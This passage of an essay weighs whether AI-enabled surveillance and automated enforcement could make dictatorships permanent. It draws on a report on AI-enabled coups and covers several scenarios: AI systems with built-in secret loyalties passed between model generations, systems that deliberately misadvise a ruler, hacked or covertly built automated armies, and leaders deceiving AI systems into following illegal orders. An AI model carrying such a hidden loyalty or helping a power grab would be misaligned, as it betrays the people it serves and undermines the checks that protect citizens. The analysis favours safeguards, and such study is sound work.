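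The two sources' estimates are closer than they look, because they cover different periods. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, which is about 0.5 per cent a century if the risk is spread evenly. 80,000 Hours puts the risk over roughly the next century below 1 per cent, though its looser definition doesn't require a single world government.

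Caplan's estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall figure would imply about a one in five chance of a single world state. So whether dissidents can hide hardly affects his estimate, which depends very heavily on whether countries merge.

One objection to the whole argument, which Caplan reports, is that George Orwell was wrong about technology, because photocopiers and fax machines helped people in the Soviet bloc to organise and to learn about the outside world. Caplan accepts that this may be true of the past but doubts that it tells us much about the future. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the book, suggested that a breakthrough in AI could let one country subjugate the others. Caplan thought it highly implausible that any country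 could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

80,000 Hours raises the more practical objection that a would-be eternal dictator has to get many difficult things right. It gives him only a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, even if the technology allows it and he tries. Both sources say that all these numbers are guesses. The 5 per cent is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to fight back, so it is not a reason to stop worrying about whether people can still resist.

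### Watching the officers

If Svolik's count is a guide, a dictator has more to fear from a few hundred colleagues than from millions of citizens. These colleagues are also much easier to watch. The security service already has their names, faces and phone numbers. A colonel can't leave his phone at home for an afternoon as easily as someone carrying a leaflet can, because his job requires him to be reachable. His driver will also notice where he goes.

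False alarms also do little to hide plotters in a group as small as a country's senior officers. Suppose ten of the 500 most senior officers are plotting a coup, and a test classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It will flag about ten plotters and five loyal officers, so two-thirds of the people flagged are guilty. When the same test screened a million citizens, only about one in a thousand of those flagged was guilty, because plotters were so rare.

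Plotters also have to take risks that leaflet writers can avoid. An officer who wants to remove the president must ask others to join him before he can be sure of their views. If he approaches ten people and each approach has a 5 per cent chance of getting back to the president, the plot stays secret about 60 per cent of the time. If surveillance raises the risk to 15 per cent per approach, the plot stays secret only about 20 per cent of the time.

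Some coups need very few people, however. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought report, mentions that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and that ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups succeed if the rest of the army stays in barracks, which may depend less on secret agreements than on what other officers expect to happen. Surveillance can also provoke a coup, because a loyal general who learns that the software has flagged him may decide that seizing power is safer than waiting to be arrested.

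A service that watches the elite also becomes a power within it. Recent reports from Russia hint at this. According to the news site InternetUA's summary of a June 2026 Financial Times report, the FSB, the main successor to the KGB, is taking over decisions about internet access that civilian bodies used to make. A headline on the Bulgarian site Mediapool calls the result the most serious split yet in Putin's elite. That may be an exaggeration, but dictators have long faced the problem that whoever keeps the files on all the other officials has less reason to fear them, and perhaps less reason to fear the ruler.

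### When software can replace the people who might refuse

Automation could let a ruler run the surveillance files himself and so depend less on other people. Every analyst who reads a report, informer who supplies one and officer who makes an arrest could warn the target, talk to a journalist or refuse to cooperate. In October 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both refused President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line carried it out, but the refusals made the order a national scandal.

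Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people. In the simplest version, a head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal only to him. If the public then goes on strike, machines do the strikers' work. He can later also replace the people who helped him into power, which would leave nobody in the government able to bargain with or overthrow him.

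The leaders of an AI project could gain control instead of the head of state. They could build a secret loyalty to themselves into their AI systems, and each generation of systems would pass it on to the next. They could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Davidson and colleagues describe how a coup could be carried out without persuading any soldiers, by hacking an automated army or secretly building a new one.

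Replacing human enforcers with machines would be worse for evasion than cheaper analysis. An underground group can hope to win over a conscript or a police clerk. If machines did those jobs, the group would have nobody to win over, even if it stayed perfectly hidden.

Developers can design AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and Davidson and colleagues expect pressure on them to do so, but worry about unclear cases. In one of their scenarios, a military system learns to follow both the law and the head of state, but its designers never settle which comes first. AI systems may also know less about their situation than a human officer would, so a leader could deceive them about recent events or search for legal arguments that get them to comply.

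Even well-designed refusal would work differently in machines than in people. Suppose 100 officers are ordered to fire, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is over 99 per cent, and one refusal may encourage others. If the order goes instead to 100 copies of the same model, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing but all responding alike, the chance that any of them refuses is still 5 per cent. A government that wanted to preserve the check provided by independent human decisions would need several different systems from different suppliers.

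Much of this is further off than AI-scale surveillance. Davidson and colleagues wrote about AI that surpasses the best human experts and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Software can already do much of an analyst's work, but arrests still mostly require people. For some years, rulers may be able to see much more than the Stasi could but still depend, as Honecker's successors did after Leipzig, on officers who can refuse orders. How well evasion works in those years matters less if the officers remain willing to disobey, and much less if the law slows their replacement.

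### When surveillance exposes the ruler

The cameras that watch a city's residents also film the ruler's bodyguards. After Israel used hacked traffic cameras in the operation that killed Iran's supreme leader, Russia's security services reportedly turned off a camera system that protects Putin and other leaders. NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026) reports that this system is separate from Moscow's main camera network, and that the services checked it for weaknesses an attacker could exploit over the internet before reconnecting it. *Kremlin Restricts Putin CCTV System After Fears AI Could Reveal Leader Movements* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that engineers first isolated the system from the internet.

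These reports all go back to one Financial Times article with unnamed sources, and they differ on the details. Stenlund (2026), in *Putins panik*, writes that only parts of the system shut down. If the story is right, AI has made old footage dangerous to the people who ordered it. NEWSru.co.il notes that hacking cameras achieves little without software to go through the pictures.

The episode is weaker evidence that surveillance undermines the rulers who build it. The shutdown was short, the repair seems to have been simple, and none of the reports mentions any change to the cameras that watch everyone else. A hacked camera network may help a foreign air force, but it does not help a dissident in Moscow. The lasting disadvantage for the ruler is probably that he has to choose between security and usefulness, because an isolated camera system is harder to combine with other databases.

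A ruler's own systems can also mislead him. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Software bypasses only some of the officials who might withhold bad news, as the red health codes in Henan showed. Depending on software also creates a new risk, because an AI system secretly loyal to someone else could deliberately give the ruler bad advice, and he might trust it more than he would trust a minister. Errors like these may shorten a dictator's rule, but not reliably. Stalin's mistake led to millions of Soviet deaths, yet he stayed in power.

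### Safeguards that don't require anyone to hide

The most durable legal safeguard is probably a limit on collecting and keeping records, because a new ruler who repeals it still can't recover records that were never made or have been deleted. If a country deletes camera footage after 30 days, a ruler who abolishes that rule on his first day can search only the previous month. With five years of footage, he could find out who attended opposition meetings long before he took power. To have much effect, the limit would also have to cover private companies, because governments can buy their records.

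A ban on linking databases gives less protection after a takeover, because the records already exist and the ruler only has to connect them. It is more useful before a takeover, when it stops officials from casually assembling a profile of anyone they dislike. But it might also prevent the police from seeing records that would clear an innocent suspect.

Privacy technology can make such limits harder to break. A camera that counts visitors and immediately discards the pictures leaves none to search later, although a software update could make it start recording. Encryption hides what people say but not necessarily whom they contact, and Creţu and colleagues could often recognise people from records of who contacted whom.

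Courts can enforce these rules only while governments obey their rulings. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Nikolay Glukhin, the Moscow metro protester, nearly four years after his arrest. By then the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had expelled Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. Courts also sometimes side with the police, as they did over face recognition in London. Courts are most useful early on, when a ruling can still delay a surveillance system that a future ruler would want to use.

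Suppliers can also refuse, as Anthropic did in 2026. It wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

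The dispute shows that a supplier can suffer for refusing. The refusal made the government's demand public, much as the resignations of 1973 did, but it could not stop the government from using AI for surveillance. If five companies could do the work and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about one time in three. A government can also run an open model on its own computers without asking anyone.

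The court's reasoning also points to a difficulty. A company that can restrict how the army uses its software checks the government's power, but it is also a private group with power over the army. Davidson and colleagues would address this by having governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no company could control the whole force through AI that is secretly loyal to it. This policy would also make it easier for a government to do without a supplier that refuses certain uses. On balance, an army secretly loyal to a company seems the worse risk, but the trade-off is awkward for anyone who hopes companies will restrain governments.

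Davidson and colleagues also recommend outside audits for secret loyalties, rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, and a limit on how much military AI any one person can command. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power. Their best reply is that many leaders would attempt a takeover only if they saw a clear opportunity, so even a safeguard that can be slowly removed may prevent some attempts. This is a reason to adopt the limits before anyone knows whom they will constrain.

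### How much depends on evasion

To separate evasion from the other checks, suppose that each year a dictatorship has a 3 per cent chance of ending through a coup, 1 per cent through an uprising, 1 per cent through defeat by another country and 2 per cent through a change that its own leaders begin. These rates are invented, and real ones would vary widely between countries.

| What the ruler manages to prevent | Chance of ending each year | Average time until it ends |
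|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 14 years |
| Half of all coups and uprisings, by watching people better | 5% | 20 years |
| All coups and uprisings, by automating enforcement | 3% | 33 years |
| Also any change begun by the leaders, by solving succession | 1% | 100 years |
| Also defeat by another country | 0% | Never |

In this example, better surveillance makes the dictatorship last six years longer, which is terrible for the people living under it but far from permanent. The largest increases come from removing the checks that don't depend on hiding, and the dictatorship becomes permanent only when the last of them is gone. Most of the long-term risk therefore seems to depend on whether enforcers can refuse, whether successors can change course and whether other countries remain free and strong. Where evasion does matter, officers' ability to talk privately is probably more important than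 leaflet writers' ability to stay anonymous.

The example treats the routes as separate, which understates the value of evasion. Soldiers are more likely to refuse orders when they have read more than the government's account of the protesters, and reformers are more likely to act when there is an opposition to deal with. When Poland's rulers decided to negotiate in 1988, they had a movement to negotiate with, partly because its members had kept printing for seven years in kitchens and basements that the secret police had not found.
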